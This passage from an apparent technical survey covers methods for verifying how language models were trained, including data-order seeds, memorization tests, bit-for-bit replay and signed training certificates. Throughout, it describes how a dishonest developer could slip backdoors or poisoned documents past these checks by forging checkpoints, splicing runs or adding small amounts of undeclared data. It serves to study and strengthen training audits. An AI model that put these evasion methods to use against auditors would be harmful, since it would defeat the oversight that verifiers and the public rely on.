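Random selection doesn't help when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example, or any other example with almost the same gradient. For this case, the trainer also has to prove whether the gradient of each example in a batch is within a set distance of the deleted example's gradient. A verifier with a list of poisoned documents could in principle request the same comparison for each one. How to handle a match is unresolved, since the matching example may belong to someone else who wants it used.

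Wang and colleagues timed their method on very small models. For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, which has a few dozen weights, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps would take about 4.7 hours. The gradient comparison, timed on a linear regression model, took another 0.62 seconds.

### Forging before the official run

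If the trainer publishes a hash of each batch as it trains, it can't substitute other batches afterwards. But Thudi and colleagues point out that the trainer could first train in secret, then use what it learned to choose the batches for a second, official run. Allowing only one training run would prevent this, but they consider such a rule difficult to enforce.

The second run is harder to forge than a record made afterwards, because it doesn't return to a real checkpoint at every step and small differences can accumulate. In a one-weight example by Dixit and colleagues, changing the first of 20 training points from −0.5 to 0.2 moves the final weight from about −2 to about 2. They also prove that the difference stays small if the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and the gradients stay close enough, but the error surfaces of neural networks generally aren't shaped that way.

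A developer who wants a backdoor may not need to reproduce the original weights. Thudi and colleagues describe earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues in which the order of clean training data was enough to teach a model behavior that the data didn't contain, much as poisoning would. A developer who did this could truthfully say that it had used no poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues require the data order to come from a seed computed from the dataset, which takes away the trainer's direct control over the order.

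## Proof-of-training-data: fixing the data order and testing for memorization

A forger who starts from real checkpoints needs to change only the batches that contained the flagged documents. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol meant to make it impossible to change one batch in isolation. In this protocol, the first aimed at the dataset itself, the order of the training data depends on every document in it. To check that the checkpoints really followed that order, the verifier uses the fact that a model is, for a while, unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues offered the protocol as an opening proposal, supported by experiments but not by a proof of security.

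### Deriving the order from the data

Before training, the trainer hashes each document d₁, …, d_a, joins the hashes into one long string, adds a random number s_rand, and hashes the whole string again. The result is the seed:

s = H(H(d₁), …, H(d_a), s_rand)

Two public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the document order. Their output looks random, but the same seed always gives the same output, so the verifier can recompute both. The trainer leaves the last documents in the order out of training and uses them as a validation set. Because the seed determines which documents these are, the trainer can't fill the set with unusually easy or hard ones.

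Suppose a dataset has six documents, A to F, and the seed gives the order D, A, F, B, E, C, with a checkpoint after every three documents. F is poisoned, and after training the developer wants to declare a harmless document G in its place. G has a different hash from F, which changes the joined string and therefore the seed. The new seed gives different starting weights and an unrelated order, perhaps B, G, D, C, A, E. The real first checkpoint came from training on D, A and F, but the developer now has to claim that it came from B, G and D, and the rest of the order is wrong too.

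In a run with 18 segments (the stretches between checkpoints), only about one document in 18 would land in its old segment by chance. Editing a single comma in F would have the same effect.

The rule also stops a forger from designing data to produce a known checkpoint. To construct a batch that moves the model from one checkpoint to the next, the forger has to know the weights at the first. But adding that batch to the dataset changes the seed, so a run with the new seed starts from different weights and never passes through the ones the batch was designed for. A forger could get around this with a batch that pushed the model in a chosen direction whatever its weights were, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make one.

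The trainer can still influence the data order through s_rand, a 32-bit number that lets them run several experiments on the same data. It allows about 4.3 billion different seeds, and a trainer could try many before training and keep a convenient one. Getting one particular document into the last of 18 segments would take about 18 tries, and getting seven there would take about 600 million. Arranging thousands of documents this way is infeasible, so the trainer can control where a few documents fall but can't fit a whole training history to a finished model.

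Choi and colleagues argue informally that a different dataset, with its own seed, is very unlikely to lead to the same final weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has 100! equivalent arrangements, a number with 158 digits, and random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. If the arrangements are far apart, a forger would have to try an infeasible number of seeds to end near one particular set of weights.

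The argument fails for linear regression, where every starting point leads to roughly the same solution, and for a network trained on data whose labels are all zero. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions a network must meet for it to hold.

The developer must do all of this before training. A developer who shuffled the data in the ordinary way can't adopt the rule afterwards, because the released weights came from a different order. The protocol can therefore check only models whose developers prepared for it, although they have to change little beyond the seeds and the shuffling.

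### Measuring what the model has just learned

The verifier now knows which documents the model should have learned from in each segment. To see whether it did, the verifier computes a memorization score for a document d at a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = (mean loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

The score is positive when the model predicts d better than it predicts comparable documents that it never trained on. The jump in the score over segment i is

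Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

If the mean validation loss falls from 3.50 to 3.45 during a segment while the loss on d falls from 3.52 to 3.38, the score rises by 0.09, from −0.02 to 0.07. The loss on d falls by 0.14, but 0.05 of that is general improvement, which the validation set shares.

The jump tends to be largest in the segment that contained d because a training step helps the documents in its own batch more reliably than it helps anything else. To a first approximation, a step on a batch of b documents with learning rate η changes the loss on d by −η times the dot product of d's gradient, g_d, with the batch's average gradient. If d is in the batch, one term of that average is g_d itself, and it contributes

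−(η/b) · ‖g_d‖²

This can't be positive, so d's own contribution always pushes its loss down. The other documents' gradients and every later step may raise or lower the loss on d. As training continues, the model keeps what it learned from d that is useful elsewhere and gradually loses the rest. The score therefore peaks at the first checkpoint after the model sees d, then declines.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) supports this account with measurements on Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. Sequences that appear many times in the training data need that repetition to be memorized, partly because other training updates make the model forget them.

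The effect on one document is small, and the ranges of jumps for trained and untrained documents overlap. But Choi and colleagues found that within the right segment most documents jump by more than the median, so the verifier can look for the pattern in a small random sample.

### Testing the order and the amount of skipped data

To test the order, the verifier estimates the median jump at checkpoint W_i across the whole training set. It then samples documents that the transcript places in segment i and counts how many jump by more than the median. If the transcript's order is unrelated to the real one, each document has an even chance of exceeding the median. With 100 documents, 65 or more would exceed it only about 0.2 percent of the time. The verifier can also pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so that it needs fewer documents from each.

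This test can identify which segment a document belonged to, but not its position within the segment. The trainer therefore has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, because with only one the test could not distinguish one data order from another.

A second test looks for documents that the trainer declared but didn't use. The verifier finds the 10th percentile of the jumps for validation documents, then measures what share of the segment's declared documents have jumps below it. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below this threshold, but about a tenth of skipped documents should, because they behave like validation documents.

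Let κ be the share of the segment that the trainer skipped, q the share of trained documents below the threshold, and v the share of validation documents below it, here 10 percent. The share of declared documents below the threshold is then

(1 − κ) · q + κ · v

Since the first term can't be negative, the total is at least κ · v. Dividing it by v gives a number, λ, that is at least as large as κ. If 1 percent of trained documents fall below the threshold, the verifier would see this:

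| Share really skipped (κ) | Declared documents below the threshold | Estimated upper limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.45% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 95% | 9.55% | 95.5% |

A λ of 10 percent means that the trainer skipped at most a tenth of the segment, and possibly none of it. A high λ is a reason to replay the segment.

The derivation assumes that the skipped documents are a random sample of the segment, but a trainer could choose which documents to skip. If it skipped documents that closely resemble others in the same segment, the model would improve on them anyway, few would fall below the threshold, and λ could come out too low. Choi and colleagues also assume that the threshold hardly changes when some data is missing. They point out that λ can fall slightly below the true share when almost no trained documents are below the threshold.

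### Joined runs, invented checkpoints and missing data

The main experiments used the 124-million-weight GPT-2 model described earlier, which was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It trained on 8.8 billion tokens, just under one pass through the data. Checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because the Pythia developers had released the exact order of the training data.

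In an honest GPT-2 run, each data segment's average memorization score was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. This also held when the model went through the data twice in different orders. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with a random data order instead of the true one.

They then simulated several kinds of false transcript. One joined two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint, which would let a trainer hide the data it used in the early part of the second run. The weights moved much further at the join than anywhere else, as in the spliced runs that Jia and colleagues had considered. The memorization scores also revealed the join. A real checkpoint still has traces of data segments from well before the most recent segment, but the first checkpoint after the join had none from the run that supposedly came before it.

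A trainer could avoid the large movement by inventing checkpoints that lead gradually from one run to the other. Choi and colleagues trained a model up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest with weighted averages of that checkpoint and the final one. They chose the averages so that the validation loss exactly matched that of an honest run. But the invented checkpoints had not just been trained on a new batch of data, so they lacked the usual memorization peaks, and testing 1 percent of the data was enough to detect this. The result was the same when they invented checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model.

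A trainer could repair the peaks by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the right segment. Choi and colleagues think the extra movement in the weights might reveal this, but they report no experiment that tests it.

To test for missing data, they left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment while declaring all of it. Across 20 random seeds, and using 1 percent of the data, λ consistently distinguished complete segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5 percent was missing. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models. In the 1-billion-weight model, its upper limit on the missing data in an honest run was about 5 percent, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. In the 70-million-weight model, the limit was too loose to be useful.

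These tests suit a regulator who wants to know whether a developer used the safety examples it was required to include. If the developer left out a large share of them, the missing examples' scores would not jump when they should. In the case of the developer with the poisoned documents, the danger is data that the transcript omits.

### Why added data escapes the memorization tests

A developer could compute the seed from a clean dataset, train on that dataset in the correct order, and slip extra documents into some of the batches. The seed would be correct, and every declared document's score would jump as it should because the document was in its declared segment. The verifier couldn't compute scores for the extra documents because it wouldn't have them. Liu and Sharma likewise argue that a valid memorization pattern is compatible with undeclared poisoning.

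Choi and colleagues tried this by adding data to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. They added either 50 percent more text from OpenWebText or 5 percent more from GitHub, which mostly hosts code. The memorization test detected no difference in either case.

Additions this large moved the weights further than usual, so the verifier could see a spike at the affected segment and replay that segment. The replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by more than repeated honest runs differed from each other. In a separate experiment on the smallest Pythia model, replay also revealed an addition of about 3 percent (1/32).

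The developer could suppress the spike by dropping as much declared data as it added, but the test for skipped data might then catch it. It could also add a little data to every segment so that none stands out. The protocol therefore includes replaying a few randomly chosen segments, which is probably enough to hit one with additions if most segments contain them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments would remain undetected.

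Poisoning fits that description. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments was five percent of a segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or 49,000 pages of 500 tokens. A hundred poisoned pages would come to 50,000 tokens, about 1/500 of that. Replacing a hundred declared pages with them would mean skipping about 0.01 percent of the segment. In the example above, if the segment contained about a million pages of that length, λ would rise from 10 percent to about 10.009 percent, far too small a change to notice.

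A verifier who already has the poisoned documents has a better chance of detecting their use. It could compute the documents' memorization scores at every checkpoint, whether or not the developer declared them, and look for a segment in which the scores rise sharply together. A hundred documents might give a clear signal, though a single one probably wouldn't. Choi and colleagues didn't test this method, and it would miss any poisoned documents the verifier doesn't have. It also requires genuine checkpoints, which the other checks can provide evidence for but can't guarantee.

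### Combining the tests, and what they cost

The full protocol uses tests that need little computation to choose which segments to replay. The verifier first confirms that the last checkpoint is the released model and that the starting weights and data order match the seed. For every segment, it then runs the two memorization tests and looks for sudden changes in the validation loss or in how far the weights moved. After most failures, the verifier adds the segment to a list for replay. If a segment fails the order test, the verifier first repeats the test with a larger sample, and if the segment fails again, it can investigate further or reject the transcript. The verifier also adds some random segments to the list, then replays everything on it. It divides the replay error by the distance the weights moved, so a record made of tiny movements doesn't pass automatically.

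At 1 percent sampling, the new tests use about 1.3 percent as much computation as training. The verifier needs four sets of losses for each segment: two for the declared documents, before and after, one for a sample from the whole training set, and one for the validation documents. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 percent

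This leaves out hashing the dataset, which takes comparatively little work, and replay, which takes much more. Replaying one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run adds another 5.6 percent of the training compute. In the Pythia runs, which have 144 checkpoints, one segment adds about 0.7 percent. A verifier worried about undeclared data would have to use most of its compute on replay.

### Does the effect hold in larger models?

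The memorization effect grew clearer with model size across the Pythia models and weakened toward the end of training, when the learning rate was lower. The last 18 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight model barely showed it, while in the 1-billion-weight model it was still clear at the end. Choi and colleagues found this encouraging, but they had tested only small language models, and they expected that image models, which often see the same data many times, might need different tests.

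Later work found the same rise and fall. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens, about 24 times as much text as in the GPT-2 experiment, and tracked how well it predicted three of the training batches. Its predictions of each batch improved sharply right after it trained on that batch, then lost much of the gain. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted passages into the training data 256 times each. Memorization rose until the insertions stopped, then decayed.

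The more slowly the effect fades, the further apart the checkpoints can be. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measured forgetting in a model with 7 billion weights and found that it lost newly acquired facts roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. It lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 after the peak as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If general text behaves like these facts, checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would miss the peak but still capture a good part of the effect. Forgetting was faster with a batch size of 128 than with 2,048, so a trainer who uses small batches may need to save checkpoints more often.

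*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a less favorable result. It tracked which email addresses a model could reproduce at different points in training. Immediate memorization became rarer as training went on, especially in larger models, and many addresses became extractable only later. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because reproducing an address exactly is a much stricter standard than a small drop in average loss. But it suggests that a verifier should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single document late in training.

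These studies examined how models learn and forget rather than how to catch a dishonest trainer. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that added a hidden goal to the fine-tuning of a 4-billion-weight model. The attack changed 86 percent of the targeted predictions whether or not a memorization check was used. However, *OVIG* tested only a version of that check, not the whole protocol. The later framework *SciCheck* (2026) likewise treats statistics as insufficient evidence that a run took place. It also replays training segments chosen at random after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints.

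### Limits that the protocol's designers acknowledge

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small additions of poisoned or copyrighted text, or small direct edits to the weights, which can insert a backdoor without any training data. A trainer might hide a larger addition of data by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, which would reduce the suspicious change in the weights. Choi and colleagues hadn't determined whether this would work without making the model worse, or whether a combination of attacks could defeat checks that catch each one separately.

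The seed rule requires the dataset to exist before training on it begins. If data arrives in large installments, the trainer can compute a new seed for each. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, so nobody can hash the data in advance. The same problem arises when several models train together and produce data for each other. A model that went through reinforcement learning would therefore need another check for that stage, even if its earlier training followed the protocol.

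Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could hand over only hashes of its files and supply the full files on a secure computing cluster during the check, because the verifier otherwise sees all of the trainer's secrets.

The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. If that is too expensive, Choi and colleagues propose that the trainer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then apply the protocol to the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and the process would repeat until a segment is short enough for the verifier to replay. Even then, the verifier would miss added data that changes the weights by less than the replay tolerance.

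## OPEN-1B: a training run anyone can repeat bit for bit

Every replay check described so far has needed a tolerance, and false records and small amounts of undeclared data can go undetected if their effects fall within it. In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model trained so that a replay gives the same bits on any supported machine. A verifier can therefore reject a training step if a single bit differs.

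### Why the same step gives different bits

Weights drift when a training run is replayed because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so they are further apart at larger magnitudes. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format, where values near 65,504 are 32 apart. Since −65,504 + 1 rounds back to −65,504, the sum 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) is 0, while (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 is 1.

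Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, where each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits such a sum among threads that run at the same time, then combines the partial sums. The splits, and therefore the order of addition, depend on the chip and the software. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this order affects the final bits more than anything else does. Two programs can each give the same result on every run and still produce different results from each other. This explains why Suliman and colleagues could reduce the replay error to zero on one type of chip but not between types.

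Chips differ in smaller ways too. Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different chips.

### A hash in place of a tolerance

With bitwise reproducible training, the verifier no longer measures the distance between the replayed checkpoint, W′, and the recorded one, W. The test becomes

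H(W′) = H(W)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Nobody has to calibrate a tolerance for each chip and model, and the verifier doesn't need a copy of W, only its hash. For a run the size of OPEN-1B's, saving the weights and optimizer state after each of the 80,957 steps would take about 1.3 petabytes. A 256-bit hash for each step takes about 2.6 megabytes.

Fang and colleagues' spoofs, which use tiny weight updates, and Thudi and colleagues' approximate forgeries would both fail this test. Even if a different batch gave exactly the same gradient, nobody could swap it in for the original afterwards, because OPEN-1B's published hashes also cover the data.

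### How Gensyn made the run repeatable

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens over about a month, using six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. The data came from four public collections totaling about 450 billion tokens in 332 million documents. Roughly 80 percent of it was web text, and the rest was code, science and mathematics. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network where people trade on the outcomes of events and an AI model decides what happened, using a computation anyone can re-run.

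The arithmetic relies on RepOps, a library that performs each operation in a fixed order on every type of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for 32-bit training on a single GPU. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can calculate the entries of the result in any order, but it must add the products within each entry in sequence. Where chips behave differently, RepOps makes them all match the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs discard numbers very close to zero, so the others must too. Each random number depends only on the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip draws the same one.

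The replay must also use the same data in the same order. Ordinary data loaders change the batches when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn's data loader first arranges all the text into one sequence of numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, using only the seed and the list of files. It then assigns the windows to the GPUs in turn. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 (counting from 0) if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 18 if there are 32, but it contains the same text either way.

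The GPUs then combine their gradients, and the order of this sum matters too. During training, the eight GPUs in each machine add their gradients in numerical order, and the machines combine the results in fixed pairs. A single computer replaying the step processes the 48 shares one after another and adds their gradients in the same pattern.

Gensyn did most of the large matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers because reproducible 16-bit arithmetic was too slow. Integer sums are also exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The rest of the model, including the input and output layers, used floating point.

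After every step, the system hashed the data batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and each time Gensyn restarted from an earlier checkpoint. *OPEN-1B* reports that Gensyn used the hashes from the repeated steps to validate the restarts. This check tests repeatability on the original cluster but not on other hardware.

### What it cost

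Gensyn compared its system with ordinary training in PyTorch, a standard software framework, using the same architecture and data. These are the speeds in tokens per second:

| Method | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

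Without hashing, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network between the machines delayed PyTorch more, so a faster network might widen it again. With hashing, which the real run used, the 8-bit version was about 6.7 times slower on six machines. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

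Other work suggests that exact arithmetic needn't be this slow. Yang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in 27 small GPU programs, and 19 ran within 10 percent of their usual speed. They also describe DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model whose developers made the entire training system deterministic, reportedly with little or no loss of speed in most matrix multiplications. A deterministic system isn't guaranteed to produce the same bits on another company's chips, but it may be enough for a verifier who can use the same hardware.

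The model is fairly weak. It averaged 25.4 on a standard set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. On a test of common-sense sentence completion the scores were 48.6 and 67.5, although OPEN-1B did better on a set of difficult science questions. OLMo trained on ten times as much text, so most of the gap may not come from making the training reproducible. A fairer comparison is with the same recipe run in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch. OPEN-1B's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that run's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability.

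### Dividing the replay among volunteers

Gensyn released a tool that repeats training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors, and compares the results with the published hashes. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes, and a home computer much longer. The whole run would take one H100 about 3.7 years.

Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which divides the run into 810 segments. With one H100 each, 810 volunteers could repeat the whole run by taking one segment each, which would take about 40 hours on average. They would also have to confirm that the initial weights came from the declared seed and that each segment began exactly where the previous one ended.

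Anyone who doubts a report of a mismatch can repeat the disputed step. A report that a step passed is harder to trust, because a dishonest volunteer could approve it without running anything. Each step therefore needs at least one honest checker. If a dishonest volunteer is the only one assigned to a segment, that segment remains unverified even if the other 809 volunteers are honest.

### Settling a disagreement

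Repeating even one step can be too much work for a court or a small customer. If two parties run the same training from an agreed starting point and end with different weights, there must be a first operation on which they differed, and a referee needs to check only that one. Canetti and colleagues proposed this method for ordinary computer programs in 2013.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, applied it to neural networks. "Optimistic" means the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. An auditor repeats the whole training run, and each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they follow the differing branches down to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, that takes ten comparisons. A judge can then examine the stretch of training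 just before that checkpoint and penalize either the trainer or an auditor who raised a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

To get matching bits from different GPUs, Srivastava and colleagues calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences, but two nearly equal results can still round in opposite directions, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 would if rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the errors will always be small enough for this to work, and that the rounding records for GPT-2 took up 18 megabytes per step.

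Arun and colleagues' own system, *Verde*, uses RepOps and narrows the dispute further. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps, each trainer saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and one trainer slips a poisoned document into step 4,188:

1. The trainers send the referee their checkpoint hashes, which agree at step 4,000 and differ at step 4,400.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and save 20 new checkpoints. The hashes agree at step 4,180 and differ at step 4,200.
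3. Both repeat those 20 steps and hash every one. They agree after step 4,187 and differ after step 4,188.
4. Both list the operations within step 4,188 in the same order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.

Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5 percent of the job. In this case the trainers first differ in the data, and the referee, who has the declared dataset, can see which trainer used the right batch without doing any training. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's specification. The referee has to recompute a single operation only if its inputs match and its outputs differ. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can divide a large operation into smaller ones.

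If at least one trainer is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept the correct result, however many others lie. If all of them report different false results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the one that remains. If they all report the same false result, no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues note that trainers who use the same data center could also suffer the same fault, so they need to be independent in practice.

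Random checks and Choi and colleagues' memorization tests would usually miss a poisoned document in a single training step. Bit-for-bit comparison makes it as easy to find as a large fraud, but someone has to repeat the entire run first.

### Imitating the chip instead

RepOps makes the trainer use slower arithmetic. With *Hawkeye*, the trainer changes nothing, and the verifier reproduces the GPU's own arithmetic on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its matrix units add numbers, so Badash and colleagues fed them chosen numbers and worked out the rules from the results. The units in one generation of chips add 16 products to a running total in two groups of eight, while those in the next generation add all 16 at once. Both generations cut off excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

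A program that followed these rules matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. Badash and colleagues also report an exact match for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which take 40 to 53 seconds each on a recent Apple processor. They consider this speed acceptable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once. But a training step of OPEN-1B's size involves roughly as much arithmetic as 220,000 of these larger multiplications, which would take about four months at that speed. A GPU version could be much faster, but they leave that for future work.

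*Hawkeye* doesn't yet cover the attention calculations in language models, the convolutions in image models, chips from other manufacturers, or training spread across several GPUs. Nobody has used it to reproduce a complete model. Yang and colleagues have filled one gap by reconstructing how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, orders its sums. Their version matched cuBLAS exactly on three recent GPUs, except in cases affected by what they believe is a bug in the library.

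### Looking for a flagged source in an open run

If someone repeats every step of OPEN-1B and all the hashes match, the declared data and settings produce exactly the released weights, so no undeclared data is needed to explain them. Anyone can search the dataset for the poisoned documents, but finding one doesn't mean the model was trained on it, because training used only about 89 percent of the dataset. The data loader's fixed order shows whether training reached a particular document, and at which step.

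The run's single final hash only fixes what Gensyn declared. *OPEN-1B* claims that this hash proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but the proof comes from repeating the steps. The paper gives no figure for how many steps people outside the company have checked, and any step that nobody has repeated could have used an undeclared document.

Matching hashes also can't reveal a fault in the code, because if the software altered the weights in some hidden way, every replay would alter them in the same way. Gensyn published the training code but describes RepOps as proprietary, which could limit how closely outsiders can inspect it. An independently written library that produced the same bits would be a good check. The trainer still chooses the documents and the seed, and a full replay would repeat the effects of any unrecognized poison in the declared data.

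A company that keeps its models closed can't use this method as it stands. Volunteers need the data, the code and the checkpoints, and a competitor could use the same files to copy the model. Some of the data may be private, or under licenses that forbid publication. The company would also have to plan for exact replay before training began and accept the slowdown. If training were five times slower, a three-month run would take 15 months on the same hardware. The company could let an inspector repeat the steps in private, but the public would then have to trust the inspector. If it published only the hashes, outsiders couldn't repeat the steps themselves.

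## Certificates written during training: Training Witnesses and ReplayAudit

Repeating all of OPEN-1B would take a single GPU years, so most verifiers will check only a sample of steps. This check is informative only if the trainer couldn't prepare the sampled steps for it. Three systems from 2026 therefore have the trainer record the run as it happens and fix the record with hashes before anyone chooses which steps to recheck. Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma, can cover training a language model from scratch. ReplayAudit and OVIG cover fine-tuning that a client has outsourced.

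### Why the draw has to come last

The trainer seals a run by publishing a hash that covers all the run's records. The random numbers used to pick which steps to check are generated only afterward, so the trainer can't plan for the selection or repair the chosen steps.

Revealing the draws gradually brings back part of the problem. In *SciCheck*, the trainer commits one epoch at a time so that it can delete most of its checkpoints as it goes. But if the verifier has ten checks in total and announces them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the tenth that it can safely fabricate the rest of the run. When a share s of the run is fabricated and the verifier draws k segments, the run passes with probability at most (1 − s)^k, but only if the trainer commits the whole run before seeing any draws. With ten draws and a tenth of the run fabricated, this probability is at most 35 percent. In tests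 on models of at most 500,000 weights, 31 to 49 percent of such runs passed, in the worst case mostly because the draws missed the fabricated part. A verifier would find a single altered segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time.

The seal also has to tie the segments together. Otherwise a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Training Witnesses and ReplayAudit both link their records by checking that each segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the submitted model.

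### One record in Training Witnesses

A program running alongside the training code writes the certificate. Its first entry fixes the starting weights, the starting optimizer state, and the compiled code that performs a training step. Each step then adds a record with up to five parts:

1. Hashes of the data batch, a fingerprint of the weights, and a hash of the optimizer state, all from before the step.
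2. A new fingerprint and a new optimizer hash from after the step.
3. A random number computed from the first two parts, the previous record, and a number unique to the run. If it falls below the check rate (1 percent in the experiments), the program replays the step.
4. The result of the replay, if there was one.
5. A hash of the checkpoint and a few sampled weights, if the trainer wants to release a checkpoint at this point.

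Each record also contains a signature and a hash of the previous record. The program uses each signing key once and then replaces it, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain.

Here the draw comes after every step instead of at the end of the run. Every step has the same 1 percent chance of being checked, whatever came before, and the checks never run out, so the trainer doesn't get the opening that *SciCheck* describes. A trainer could still start over whenever the program caught a false step, so the verifier registers one attempt per run number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that restarting would be impractical anyway, because getting a false record through would take 100 full training runs on average. That figure is right for a run with about 460 false steps, but a run with only one would get through on the first attempt 99 percent of the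 time.

The program replays a step right after it happens, on the same GPUs. This avoids differences between chips, which OPEN-1B needed much slower arithmetic to remove. The verifier later reads the certificate without repeating any training.

### Searching the certificate for a document

The record contains two hashes of the data. One is an ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole batch. The other lets a verifier search for passages. The program slides a window of L tokens along the text and computes a number at each position:

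H = t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

Here t₁ to t_L are the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. With windows of three tokens and a = 10, the tokens 4, 7, 2 and 9 give 472 and then 729. Each new value takes little work to compute from the previous one, as in 729 = (472 − 400) × 10 + 9.

A verifier with a list of poisoned documents can hash their windows in the same way and look for matches without seeing the rest of the data. The search finds only exact runs of L tokens, so it would miss a reworded copy. The hashes also prevent a trainer from keeping its use of public text collections entirely secret. Liu and Sharma built a website that compares the hashes with known collections and shows how much of the training text it could identify.

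What the certificate can establish depends on what the trainer releases with it:

| Release | What the trainer discloses | Can it certify the training data? | Can it certify that test examples were not in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open training | Training and test data, procedure, settings, weights | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Test data, architecture, weights | No | Yes |
| Interface only | Answers to queries | No | No |

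The last column is about developers who train on the tests used to grade their models, but a list of poisoned documents could replace the test examples. With open weights, the verifier can't tell what the unmatched hashes stand for, so it can rule out only documents it already has.

### Why a small edit to the weights shows up

A hash of the batch doesn't prove that the trainer used that batch, so the verifier also needs evidence about the weights. Copying and hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program takes the dot product of each row of each weight matrix with each of a set of fixed random directions, then hashes the results to form a fingerprint. The fingerprint misses a change to a row only if the change is orthogonal to every direction.

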